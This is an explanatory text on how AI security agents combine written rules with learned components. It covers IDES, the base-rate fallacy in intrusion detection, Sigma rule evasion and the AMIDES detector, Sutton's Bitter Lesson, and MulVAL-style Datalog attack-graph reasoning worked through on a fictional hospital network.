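# Domain knowledge, logic and learning in AI security agents

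## Security agents and the two sources of what they know

A security agent is software that observes a computer system and chooses security actions with some independence from people. This independence distinguishes it from older tools such as virus scanners, which compare files with a list of known malicious ones and report the matches. An agent might also decide which matches deserve investigation and whether to disconnect an affected machine before a person has looked at it.

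To choose well, the agent must know about the system it protects and the people who attack it. Its builders can write down some of this knowledge, such as which machines hold medical records. A program can extract other parts from data, such as how many records a ward's staff normally open in an hour. Much of the work of building or judging an agent is deciding what should come from each source and how to combine the two.

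### Four jobs

The US National Science Foundation funds a research institute devoted to such software, the Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation (ACTION). The institute gives security agents four jobs: finding flaws, detecting attacks, attributing them and responding.

Finding flaws means searching software and its configuration for vulnerabilities before an attacker uses them. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) ran agents on Windows drivers, the Linux kernel, the kernel of Apple's operating systems, firmware and web applications, and found that one iterative workflow carried over to all of them. They argue for agents partly because existing methods still depend on people for domain knowledge, meaning knowledge specific to a field or to the system being examined.

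Detection means reading logs and network traffic for signs of an attack. The hard cases are attacks that unfold in several steps, each of which looks harmless. Fernandez, announcing the institute for UC Santa Barbara, described a fictional city where attackers plant a flaw in the city's software, then spread through what look like glitches and odd connections until they control the water and power. The city's detector misses the whole attack because nothing in its training resembled these events.

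Attribution means identifying who is behind an attack, which may involve several groups working together. Response covers containment, repair and recovery, and a wrong decision at this stage can itself cause damage. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a finding by Knack and Burke that autonomous defence agents can contain threats quickly, but that irreversible actions call for explicit limits on authority, logs that people can audit and clear routes for escalating decisions. An agent's authorised scope is the set of systems it is permitted to touch and actions it is permitted to take.

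### Why domain knowledge is a problem of its own

The ACTION Institute began work in June 2023 as one of seven new AI institutes, with $20 million over five years, according to The Manila Times (2023). Its research plan separates the AI questions from the security ones, and two of the four AI questions concern domain knowledge. One is how best to represent this knowledge so that an agent can keep learning and reasoning throughout its life, at scale and with well-defined quality. The other is how people can supply the knowledge to agents. The remaining two deal with many agents interacting under attack and with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice.

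The question about representation, as worded, makes several conflicting demands. A person can understand a paragraph in a security manual, but a program has to interpret the prose before it can draw reliable conclusions from it. A table of network connections is easy to reason over but goes out of date whenever somebody installs a machine. If a learning program is allowed to add to the stored knowledge, somebody needs a way to tell whether the additions are any good. The institute faces this difficulty because UC Santa Barbara's summary of the project describes agents that would improve their own domain knowledge over time and draw on a shared knowledge bank.

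Machine learning alone may not give a security agent all the knowledge it needs. In Government Technology's *Universities to Train AI to Outmaneuver Cyber Threats*, Giovanni Vigna, director of the ACTION institute, said that machine learning already had a large body of research behind it. He described ACTION's mission as developing further capabilities, including logical reasoning, planning and the collection of domain knowledge, for use against opponents who adapt to the defence. His colleague David Evans said machine learning was very well suited to monitoring traffic and finding patterns in large volumes of data. Traffic data can show that a connection is unusual, but the consequences of that connection depend on what the machine at the other end is for, which the traffic may not show.

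These stated aims show that a large group of researchers saw how to represent security knowledge as an unsolved problem in 2023, but they don't establish whether the group's approach works better than learning alone.

### Written rules and learned profiles

Explicit knowledge consists of facts, rules and priorities that people have written in a form a program can use directly. A rule states that a conclusion holds whenever given conditions hold. In the 1980s, for example, the research organisation SRI International developed an intrusion detector called IDES for the US Navy. A sample rule in *IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) classifies more than three consecutive failed logins for the same user within five minutes as an attempt to break in. Because the rule doesn't depend on a user's history, it applies to new employees on their first morning just as it does to everyone else.

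A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data or experience. IDES had one too. For each user it stored statistics such as the average number of errors per session and the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around that average. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, a session with 8 errors lies (8 − 2) / 1.5 = 4 standard deviations above the average. When a session looked abnormal overall, IDES named up to five measures whose deviation exceeded 2 as the likely causes, so the error count would be a candidate. Nobody had to decide how many errors were too many for this user, and the same count would be unremarkable for someone who averages seven.

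The learned half of IDES followed the intrusion-detection model that Dorothy Denning published in 1987. In this model, a program keeps a statistical profile of each user's past behaviour, compares every new audit record (a log entry describing one event) with the profile, reports marked departures and updates the profile. Denning hypothesised that anyone exploiting a weakness will use the system abnormally. Her model was a general framework, not tied to a particular operating system or kind of attack. IDES combined it with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on the field, calls IDES the first system to use statistical and rule-based techniques in one application.

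By 1988 the statistical half tracked 36 measures: 25 for users, 6 for remote machines and 5 for the monitored system as a whole. It did not judge them one at a time. If $X$ is the list of values for a session, $\mu$ the list of that user's averages and $C$ the matrix recording how the measures vary together, IDES computed

$$t^2 = (X-\mu)^{T}\, C^{-1}\, (X-\mu)$$

and raised an anomaly when the result fell outside the range that should contain 95 per cent of sessions. Two measures that normally rise together therefore counted for less when they rose together again. The threshold also has a price that one can read straight off it. If the statistics fitted perfectly, about one ordinary session in twenty would still raise an alarm, a false-positive rate (the share of harmless events that raise an alarm) of 5 per cent.

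IDES multiplied the weight of its old data by 0.9862 every day, so a record lost half its influence after 50 days. This addressed what researchers now call concept drift, change over time in the data that makes a learned component less accurate. But because the profiles adapted, Lunt and colleagues warned, an insider who knew about them could gradually shift his or her habits until an attack looked normal. They also warned that an impostor could go unnoticed in the account of someone with erratic hours and varied work, for whom almost anything is normal.

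The rules were meant to cover these gaps. They described behaviour that is suspicious whatever the user's past, such as a login attempt on a locked account, or logins under one name from two distant places within half an hour. The designers knew that rules catch only attacks that somebody already knows about, and that the worst danger may be one that nobody has tried yet. The profiles were meant to catch such new attacks, as well as masqueraders using a stolen password.

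In 1988 the rule half was not yet fully implemented. *A Real-Time Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES)* (Lunt, Tamaru and colleagues, 1992) describes it in operation with 42 rules, six of which served only the interface. The statistical detector was meant to define normal behaviour for a user, while the rules were meant to define proper behaviour. The rule system took in each audit record as a new fact, then drew every conclusion it could from that fact and the ones it already held.

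The rule system caught what it was programmed to catch, such as users who had gained administrator privileges. But it could not use some of what its developers had learned about weaknesses in Unix, the operating system it monitored. Several rules would have needed the arguments that users typed after a command, and Unix's audit log did not record them.

Lunt and colleagues wrote in 1992 that the combination "should have greater detective power than either component by itself", but they were still planning experiments on the effectiveness of the version installed at the FBI. The two components ran side by side and drew their conclusions separately. A "resolver" to weigh their outputs against each other was also still planned. With thousands of users, the designers thought it reasonable to expect hundreds of anomalies a day, most of them false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are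 correct, would therefore be low. They proposed to address this by adding more explicit knowledge. A resolver with information about who had just changed jobs or moved offices could dismiss an alarm before anyone spent time on it.

SRI kept both halves in the successor system, which SRI International's *Next-Generation Intrusion-Detection Expert System (NIDES)* describes as having two complementary detection units.

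### Three kinds of learned component

The IDES team also planned to add a neural network, which they hoped would make finer distinctions and raise fewer false alarms. They noted that such networks provide no explanation for their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. The learned knowledge is spread across the weights, so a person cannot read it as a list of rules. Systems that combine learned neural components with rules or other symbols of defined meaning are called neurosymbolic.

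Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. The policy maps what the program observes to the action it takes. Because early trials include many bad actions, researchers in network defence usually train the program in a simulated network.

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually with further training to follow instructions. It can read program code and incident reports as well as ordinary prose, and it can run tools if suitable software supports it. Bajaj and colleagues list general knowledge, which can be augmented, among the things that agents built on such models bring to the search for flaws. That knowledge still counts as learned, because nobody can look up a single fact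 in the model's weights and correct it like a line in a table. Written instructions to a language model are harder to classify, because people write them but the model's training affects how it responds to them. A rule engine, by contrast, applies a rule every time the conditions hold.

### A hospital network

A fictional hospital with three machines illustrates these distinctions. The patient portal is a web server where patients book appointments and read test results from home. The records database holds every patient's medical record. The nurses' workstation is on a ward, where staff use it to check allergies and record the medicines they give.

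One machine can reach another if the network allows the first to open a connection to the second. The hospital permits only three such connections: from the internet to the portal, from the portal to the database, and from the workstation to the database.

| Machine | Who can reach it | What it can reach | What it matters for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient portal | Anyone on the internet | Records database | Appointments and test results; an outage is a nuisance for some hours |
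| Records database | Patient portal, nurses' workstation | Nothing | Privacy and correctness of all records; care on the ward depends on it |
| Nurses' workstation | Nothing | Records database | Safe medication, hour by hour |

The portal also runs a service with a known flaw. The supplier has published a correction, and the hospital has not yet installed it.

The facts in the table and the fact about the flaw are all explicit knowledge. No single one is alarming, but together they show that the records are within two steps of the internet, even though no outside machine can connect to the database directly. Facts of this kind suit Datalog, a simple logic language in which a program derives every fact that follows from given facts and rules. A learned component would add a different kind of knowledge, such as a profile of how many records the portal requests on an ordinary night, which would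 make a sudden bulk download stand out.

If the agent sees such a download, it could stop it by blocking the portal's connection to the database, but patients would then have to wait for their test results. Shutting down the database would also stop the download, but nurses would lose access to allergy records. The agent can't learn from the traffic which response is better, so the hospital's staff have to tell it that the ward takes priority over the portal. The agent's alignment, meaning how well its actions match the intentions and values of the people it serves, depends partly on whether staff have told it this.

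## Deciding what to write down and what to learn

Only the hospital's staff could tell the agent that the ward comes before the portal, but most of what a security agent needs could come from either people or data. A builder could type in how many records the portal may request in an hour, or let a program estimate the number from old logs. A builder could also write a rule for a malicious command, or train a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) on examples of such commands.

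### Five criteria

The list of permitted connections changes only when somebody reconfigures the hospital's network, so a written list stays correct for months. The number of records that the portal requests at night shifts with the flu season and with every change to the booking page, so a profile refitted to recent weeks will track it better than a figure typed in last January. Other facts, such as which version of a program each machine runs, change quickly in ways that past data can't predict, so the agent should read them from the machines every day and store them as explicit facts.

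Learning also requires data that resemble what the component will meet in use. The hospital has years of logs showing ordinary requests to the records database, and perhaps none showing an attack on it. In *Experimenting with neurosymbolic AI for defending against cyber attacks*, Eckhoff, Halvorsen and colleagues describe the same imbalance in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems. These teams don't know whether the vast majority of their events were harmless or malicious, and they have comparatively few labelled events from past incidents. A component can therefore often learn from data what is ordinary, but its builder usually needs another source for what an attack looks like.

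Whether the hospital's agent can learn a job from its mistakes depends on how much harm those mistakes do. If the agent sorts the morning's alarms in a poor order, a member of staff loses some minutes, so a component can learn the sorting this way. If the agent disconnects the records database by mistake, nurses give medicines without seeing allergy records. The hospital can't let a component learn from mistakes like that, so it has to write down the limit on disconnecting the database before the agent starts work.

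Some statements are easy to check. Anyone can compare the portal's software version with the supplier's notice to see whether it has the known flaw, and if a rule draws a wrong conclusion from that fact, a person can find the faulty line. It is much harder to write a rule for "This session doesn't look like the nurse who normally uses the account", because nobody can list the conditions that make it true. A learned profile can score such a session, and staff can then ring the nurse.

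Finally, an adversary may adapt. An attacker who controls the portal can choose how fast to download records, but can't change which machines the database accepts connections from without first taking over the equipment that enforces that list. Knowledge about things outside the attacker's control stays useful even after the attacker has read it, whereas an alarm threshold loses its value once published. Learned profiles are also vulnerable, since a patient insider could shift them, as Lunt and colleagues noticed in IDES, so this criterion favours neither source in general.

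The criteria can conflict. For the bulk download from the portal, learning is favoured because there is plenty of data on ordinary nights, but written limits are favoured because of the harm a wrong response would do. The builder can split the task, using a learned profile to raise the alarm and a written rule to limit how the agent may respond.

### What rare attacks do to precision

Before collecting any data, the builder can do some arithmetic to help judge whether the profile's alarms are worth having. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation that each day writes 1,000,000 log records and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate of malicious records is therefore 20 in a million. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring this rate when judging how likely an alarm is to indicate an intrusion.

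Suppose the hospital has the same figures, counting each record as one event. Its detector flags 99 per cent of malicious events and has a false-positive rate of 0.001. Each day it raises 20 × 0.99 ≈ 20 true alarms and 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones. Precision is 19.8 / 1,019.8, or about 2 per cent. With $b$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

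$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Half the alarms are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which gives $f = bd/(1-b)$. With the hospital's figures, $f$ is 0.0000198, or about one false alarm per 50,000 harmless events.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
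| 0.0001 | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.00002 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 20 | 66% |

Raising the detection rate does little to improve precision. Axelsson calculated that, at a false-positive rate of 0.00001, a detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of 66 per cent, and one that catches only 70 per cent has a precision of 58 per cent. He also doubted that people would tolerate even one false alarm for every true one. There were no experiments on this in computer security at the time, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would have lost faith in the device by that point.

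The same detector can look far better when attacks make up a larger share of the test data. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey of the data researchers use to train and test detectors, gives an example with one attack for every hundred harmless events. A detector with a 99 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would then raise 99 true alarms for every 100 false ones, a precision of about 50 per cent. In the hospital, its precision would be 0.2 per cent.

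Explicit knowledge can improve these odds by narrowing what the detector looks at. Suppose the agent uses facts about the network to set aside all but 10,000 events a day, and the 20 malicious ones remain. A false-positive rate of 0.001 then produces 10 false alarms, and precision rises from 2 to 66 per cent with no change to the detector. The gain could be smaller in practice, because the remaining events may be harder to classify and the agent will miss any attack among the events it set aside.

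### Why operators were slow to adopt learned detectors

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators of real networks made so little use of learned anomaly detection, the approach of IDES's statistical half, when researchers had published so much about it. Their central argument was that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its training data than at finding things unlike it. A shop's recommendation system finds products similar to those a customer has already bought, while an anomaly detector must find attacks unlike anything in its training data. A detector that learns only what is normal and treats the rest as suspect makes a closed-world assumption, that its training data cover everything normal, but real networks keep producing harmless events that nobody has seen before.

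Sommer and Paxson added several difficulties particular to security. Errors are more serious than in most uses of machine learning, because a poor product recommendation loses a sale at worst, while each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Good training data are scarce, traffic varies enormously even within one network, and detectors are hard to evaluate soundly. A detector reports that something is abnormal, but the operator needs to know what it means and whether it is an attack, a problem they called the semantic gap. They still saw a use for machine learning in detection, but advised researchers to give a detector a narrow task and to understand why it works.

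The observation about deployment is out of date, at least in its simple form. SANS, a security training organisation, found in its 2026 survey that 79 per cent of security operations centres use AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36 per cent have built them into a defined workflow. Help Net Security's *The SOC’s visibility gap comes down to staffing* reports 444 responses and describes the remaining teams as picking up AI case by case. In the previous year's survey, 42 per cent of centres used such tools without any customisation. "AI or machine-learning tools" is a much broader category than anomaly detectors, so wide use of them doesn't show that the specific kind Sommer and Paxson discussed now works well.

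Sommer and Paxson's points about data and variability have held up better. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets*, every network is unique, an anomaly in one may be harmless in another, and good data from real networks remain scarce. Many learning methods assume that training data and later data come from the same distribution, and changing traffic breaks that assumption. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes an open-source detector for organisations with few resources. It reports that classifiers trained on academic benchmarks failed on attack families absent from their training data, and presents this as support for Sommer and Paxson.

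*Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) compares Suricata, which checks traffic against written rules, with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The random forest had learned from a public benchmark. On the same recorded laboratory traffic, which contained 105 attacks, Suricata found 61 and raised 97 false alarms, so about six in ten of its alarms were false. The random forest found one attack and raised no false alarms. The recording held only 538 events, so the exact rates mean little, but what the random forest learned from the benchmark clearly did not carry over to the laboratory. Possible reasons include differences between the two in packet size, connection rate and mix of protocols.

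The experiment also included a strict combination that raised an alarm only when the rules and the classifier agreed, so it missed whatever the classifier missed. A builder who assigns a task to both still has to decide whether either component may raise an alarm alone.

The semantic gap has narrowed in places but hasn't closed. Eckhoff and colleagues cite studies in which analysts misused or mistrusted learned detectors because they didn't understand the scores behind the alerts. False alarms also remain a common complaint, according to a detection survey by the security company Rapid7 (2025). The base-rate arithmetic hasn't changed since 2000, and it applies to rules that fire too readily as much as to learned detectors.

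### What rules cost

People have to write the rules for an expert system, and extracting what specialists know and putting it in a form that a program can use takes so much skilled labour that it limits the whole system. Builders of expert systems call this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Specialists often can't say how they reach a judgement. An experienced analyst may see at a glance that a session is wrong, then need an afternoon to describe the signs and still not be sure that the list is complete. The work also doesn't end, because new threat reports keep appearing and, as Eckhoff and colleagues note, people often turn them into detection patterns by hand. Somebody also has to repair old rules when an update to harmless software starts to match them. Written rules can also raise too many alarms, and researchers study how to reduce them. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and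 colleagues, 2025), for example, covers the design of low-noise rules.

The designers of IDES worried that rules would miss new attacks. This problem affects rules that describe known attacks more than rules that describe permitted behaviour. The hospital's records database, for example, has no reason to open a connection to any other machine. A rule that raises an alarm whenever it does so will catch even a completely new kind of attack, provided the attack involves such a connection. Rules like this suit machines with a narrow and stable purpose, but they would be useless on a researcher's laptop, where almost any connection might be legitimate.

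Even a known attack can evade a rule if its form changes slightly. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, measured how often this is possible with Sigma, a large public collection of rules for the systems in which organisations gather and search their security logs. They examined all 292 rules about programs starting on Windows, 41 per cent of the collection. For each rule, they tried to carry out the behaviour it describes, confirmed that the rule fired, and then looked for a variant that had exactly the same effect without setting off any Sigma rule.

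The researchers could evade 110 of the rules completely and another 19 in part, together 44 per cent. For 51 more, they thought evasion was possible but couldn't confirm it. Twelve rules were broken and didn't detect what they were meant to, so even rules that people can check may go unchecked. The researchers doubt that better writing would solve the evasion problem, since no author can list every variation. Because the rules are public, an attacker can also test against them in advance.

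### Learning from the rules themselves

Uetz and colleagues kept the rules and added a learned detector, AMIDES, to catch the variants. Training a classifier normally requires recorded attacks, but they used the search terms inside the Sigma rules as malicious examples and ordinary events from the network as harmless ones. AMIDES converts each new command into a list of numbers that gives more weight to rare terms. A support vector machine, a method that finds a boundary between two classes, then determines whether the command is closer to the rules or to the network's everyday activity. The original rules run alongside AMIDES, and either can raise an alarm.

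The harmless events came from four weeks of activity in an enterprise with more than 50,000 users. The researchers trained AMIDES on the first two weeks and tested it on the last two, plus 512 evasions they had made by hand. AMIDES caught 358 of the evasions, or 70 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 74.4 million harmless events. A false-positive rate of 0.00002, the hospital's threshold for 50 per cent precision, would have meant nearly 1,500 false alarms.

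A second classifier, trained on recorded attacks that did trigger the rules, also caught about 70 per cent. The written rules were therefore about as useful for training as the recordings, and using them avoids having to record an attack for every rule. AMIDES also narrows the semantic gap by listing the rules that an attacker probably evaded. The correct rule came first for 63 per cent of the detected evasions and was among the top ten for 95 per cent.

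A hospital should expect worse results than this test produced. The harmless events all came from machines running a remote-controlled browser and related programs such as document viewers, with only 266 distinct program names among them. More varied machines would probably produce more false alarms. The people who designed the detector also produced the evasions. The detector performed worse when they deliberately left some evasions in the supposedly harmless training data, as could happen in a network that an attacker has already entered. Lowering the threshold to catch 75 per cent of the evasions would also have left only about one alarm in ten correct.

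AMIDES looks for events similar to attacks that people have already described, the kind of task Sommer and Paxson considered suitable for machine learning. It isn't meant to find completely new kinds of attack. Its success is good evidence for using learning to extend what a rule can detect, but little evidence on whether a learned detector can replace the rules.

### Will general learning overtake hand-built knowledge?

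All of this evidence concerns particular systems with particular amounts of data and computing power. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that such comparisons mislead people about the long run. He sees the same pattern throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a general method that can use much more computation overtakes the program. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation, which researchers tend to treat as fixed for the length of a project.

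Sutton's examples are strong. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, search and learning through self-play succeeded at Go. Statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract in speech recognition, and neural networks displaced hand-designed features in computer vision. Sutton concludes that people should build in "only the meta-methods" for discovering things and leave out what they have discovered. If he is right about security, writing rules is a poor use of time.

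None of Sutton's examples comes from security. A Go program can generate its own labelled data by playing itself millions of times, because the rules determine who won each game, but the hospital can't use more computation to find out which of last month's events, a million a day, were malicious. A simulated network can provide practice in responding to attacks, but Eckhoff and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often needs millions of interactions, and somebody has to build a simulator that resembles the real network. Within security, Sutton's argument is strongest for finding flaws in software, which is closer to Go because a program can often test whether a suspected flaw is real. Language models have also done well at this recently.

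Adaptive opponents are a less clear objection to his argument. Self-play worked against Go players, who also adapt, but neither side could change the rules of Go, whereas attackers can invent moves that no simulator contains. Still, adaptation is at least as much of a problem for hand-written detection rules, as the 129 evadable Sigma rules show, and a general method that retrains quickly might keep up better than people editing rules.

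Facts about a particular site are the hardest case for general learning. Data from other organisations, however plentiful, can't show that this hospital's portal can reach its records database. An agent might discover this by examining the network, as Sutton would prefer, without anyone typing it in, but it would still have to store the fact and keep it current. Staff would still have to set priorities, such as putting the ward first, however able the agent. Sutton was criticising researchers' theories of how thinking works, and an inventory of machines or a list of priorities is not such a theory. Economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, grants that scale keeps winning and asks within what limits. In security, descriptions of what attacks look like will probably be the first to give way to learning, while site facts and priorities stay explicit for much longer.

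### Assigning the hospital's tasks

A builder starting today could divide the work as follows. The entries under "both" depend most on the quality of the available data.

| Task | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Work out which machines an intruder could reach | Rules | Connections are stable and easy to check, and an attacker can't easily change them |
| Find machines with a published flaw | Rules | The agent can read software versions daily and compare them with suppliers' notices |
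| Notice the database opening a connection | Rules | It should never happen, so one rule covers even unforeseen attacks that do it |
| Notice an unusual volume of record requests | Learning | Ordinary nights supply plenty of data, and the right threshold keeps moving |
| Recognise known malicious commands | Both | Rules give an alarm a name and an explanation; a classifier catches variants |
| Spot a stolen staff account | Both | Habits differ from person to person, but staff rosters and job changes explain many false alarms |
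| Put alarms in order of urgency | Both | Past decisions by analysts provide examples; staff must state what each machine matters for |
| Choose a response to an attack | Both | A simulator can provide practice, but mistakes on the real network are too costly without written limits |
| Set which machines the agent may never disconnect alone | Rules | The answer depends on the hospital's priorities, which no traffic data contain |

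## Writing security knowledge so that a program can reason with it

The hospital's agent can use rules to work out which machines an intruder could reach. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) showed how to do this for a whole network. Their program, MulVAL, takes in facts about machines, connections and known flaws, applies general rules about how intrusions spread, and lists the data an intruder could access. They wrote the facts and almost all the rules in Datalog. A simpler version of their method is enough for the hospital.

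### The hospital in Datalog

A Datalog fact is the name of a relation followed by the things it relates. Seven facts describe the hospital:

```
attackerAt(internet).
connects(internet, portal).
connects(portal, database).
connects(workstation, database).
runs(portal, bookingService).
remoteFlaw(portal, bookingService).
stores(database, patientRecords).
```

The sixth fact means that the portal's booking service has a flaw that someone elsewhere on the network could use to take control of the machine. Four rules describe how an intrusion spreads. The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for anything that fits. The words after the percent sign are names for people to read.

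```
canReach(M) :- attackerAt(P), connects(P, M).              % direct access
controls(M) :- canReach(M), runs(M, S), remoteFlaw(M, S).  % takeover
canReach(N) :- controls(M), connects(M, N).                % onward access
exposed(D)  :- canReach(M), stores(M, D).                  % exposure
```

The simplest way to run the program is in rounds. Each round applies every rule to the current facts and adds any new facts that follow.

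1. The attacker is on the internet, which connects to the portal, so direct access gives `canReach(portal)`.
2. The portal runs a service with a remote flaw, so takeover gives `controls(portal)`.
3. The portal connects to the database, so onward access gives `canReach(database)`.
4. The database stores the patient records, so exposure gives `exposed(patientRecords)`.

A fifth round adds nothing, so the program stops. "Exposed" here means only that an intruder could open a connection to the machine holding the records. MulVAL also has rules about user accounts, privileges and file access.

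None of the four rules names a machine, so they would work for any network. MulVAL had 24 rules in 2005, and they too described general methods of attack, not particular flaws. The facts came mostly from existing tools. A scanner tested each machine for known flaws, a public database gave the effect of each flaw, and a firewall-management tool could supply the permitted connections. A newly published flaw changes the facts but usually not the rules.

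The program can also print a proof trace, the list of facts and rules from which it derived a conclusion:

```
exposed(patientRecords)                     [exposure]
  stores(database, patientRecords)          [fact]
  canReach(database)                        [onward access]
    connects(portal, database)              [fact]
    controls(portal)                        [takeover]
      runs(portal, bookingService)          [fact]
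      remoteFlaw(portal, bookingService)    [fact]
      canReach(portal)                      [direct access]
        attackerAt(internet)                [fact]
        connects(internet, portal)          [fact]
```

Anyone who doubts the conclusion can check six facts and four rules. The trace also shows where the hospital could intervene. There is only one proof, so if any fact in it is removed, the conclusion no longer follows.

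| Fact removed | Conclusions that fall | Conclusions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| `remoteFlaw(portal, bookingService)` | `controls(portal)`, `canReach(database)`, `exposed(patientRecords)` | `canReach(portal)` |
| `connects(portal, database)` | `canReach(database)`, `exposed(patientRecords)` | `canReach(portal)`, `controls(portal)` |
| `connects(workstation, database)` | None | All four |

Installing the supplier's patch removes the flaw without disrupting service for patients. Cutting the connection also protects the records, but it leaves an intruder in control of the portal and patients without their test results. If the portal had a second flaw, there would be two proofs, and fixing only one flaw would not change any conclusion.

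Ou and colleagues found a real case of this kind on a network with about 700 users. The scanner reported four flaws on the machines users worked on, but MulVAL traced a policy violation to only one of them, in an image-handling library. The other three could be exploited only from an account on the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. They fixed the library and avoided restarting machines that had been running for months. This decision relied on the assumption that only trusted people could use those accounts, which would no longer hold if someone stole a password.

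Administrators can also add a hypothetical fact, such as an undiscovered flaw, and see what would follow. On an artificial network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, MulVAL took 12 seconds to try each hypothetical flaw on its own and 273 seconds to try every pair.

### How the cost grows

A two-place relation, such as `connects`, can hold at most $n^2$ different facts about $n$ machines, and a $k$-place relation at most $n^k$. MulVAL computes each fact only once, so its running time grows polynomially with the network's size. In tests by Ou and colleagues on an ordinary PC of the time, the reasoning took 0.22 seconds for 200 machines, 3.85 seconds for 1,000 and 15.8 seconds for 2,000, so the last doubling roughly quadrupled the time. Scanning a single machine took 236 seconds, but the machines can run their scans in parallel.

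The method needs little computation because it assumes that intruders never lose what they have gained. Without this assumption, a program might have to track every possible state of the network, and $n$ true-or-false facts give up to $2^n$ states. The assumption is reasonable for finding out what an intruder could eventually reach, but less suitable for following a live attack, because defenders take machines back.

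Deriving what an intruder can reach also takes much less computation than listing every way of reaching it. Sommestad and Sandström found 495,360 attack paths through eight networks with 199 target machines in total (*An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, 2015). No administrator could read such a list, so an agent that reports to people needs a way to choose the few paths worth showing.

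### What plain Datalog leaves out

Plain Datalog has no negation, so a program can derive that an intruder controls the portal but can't conclude that the workstation is safe. The usual extension adds negation under a closed-world assumption, which treats anything the program can't derive as false. MulVAL uses this kind of negation when it checks access against the hospital's or company's policy, so any access the policy doesn't explicitly allow counts as a violation.

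That default is sensible for permissions but dangerous for flaws, because a machine that nobody has scanned looks exactly like a machine without flaws. The hospital can separate "not known" from "false" by recording the scans themselves:

```
unchecked(M) :- machine(M), not scanned(M).
```

The agent can now distinguish a machine with a reported flaw, a machine whose scan found none, and a machine that still needs a scan. A clean scan is weak evidence, though. Sommestad and Sandström cite earlier work in which scanners detected only about half the flaws in a network.

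Exceptions cause a different difficulty. Suppose the hospital introduces a nightly backup, for which the database opens a connection to a backup machine. The rule that the database should never open a connection now raises a false alarm every night. A builder could add "and not a scheduled backup" to its conditions, but the rule becomes hard to read as such clauses accumulate. Defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them, keep the exceptions separate:

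- A connection opened by the database is suspicious.
- A connection to the backup machine between 2 and 3 a.m. is not suspicious. This overrides the general rule.
- Any connection to a machine under investigation is suspicious. This overrides the exception for backups.

In plain Datalog, a new fact can only add conclusions. When rules have exceptions, a new fact can also invalidate earlier conclusions, so the agent has to reconsider them when staff open an investigation into the backup machine. Exceptions are also useful for duties and permissions, which often conflict.

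Plain Datalog also treats every fact as certain. Probabilistic versions attach a probability to each uncertain fact and compute the probability of the conclusion from these. Suppose the scanner's report of the flaw is correct with probability 0.8, and the recorded connection from the portal to the database still exists with probability 0.9. If these are independent and everything else is certain, the records are exposed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

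Now the scanner reports a second flaw in the booking service, correct with probability 0.5. This gives a second proof, with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Combining the two proofs as if they were independent would give 1 − (0.28 × 0.55) ≈ 0.85, which is too high because both proofs need the same connection. The records are exposed if the connection exists and at least one flaw is real:

$$0.9 \times \bigl(1 - (0.2 \times 0.5)\bigr) = 0.81$$

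Keeping track of shared facts takes a lot of computation. Twenty uncertain facts, each either true or false, have 1,048,576 combinations, so programs for large networks need shortcuts or approximations. Somebody must also supply the probabilities, and if those are guesses, the answer is also a guess, however precise it looks.

Even with these additions, logic can reason only from what people or tools have given it. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes symbolic systems as brittle when information is incomplete and computationally intractable in complex environments. Datalog avoids much of the intractability by limiting what can be expressed.

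### Shared vocabularies

The hospital's relations have names that its builder invented. To use knowledge from other organisations, the agent needs names that they use too.

The most widely used vocabulary for attacks is ATT&CK, a knowledge base maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are the goals an attacker pursues, and techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. Each technique has a standard identifier, such as T1566 for phishing. ATT&CK also links techniques to groups that have used them and to measures that reduce the risk. An agent that has identified a technique can therefore look up suitable measures. To work out whether the technique would work on the hospital's network, the agent also needs facts about that network and rules like those in MulVAL.

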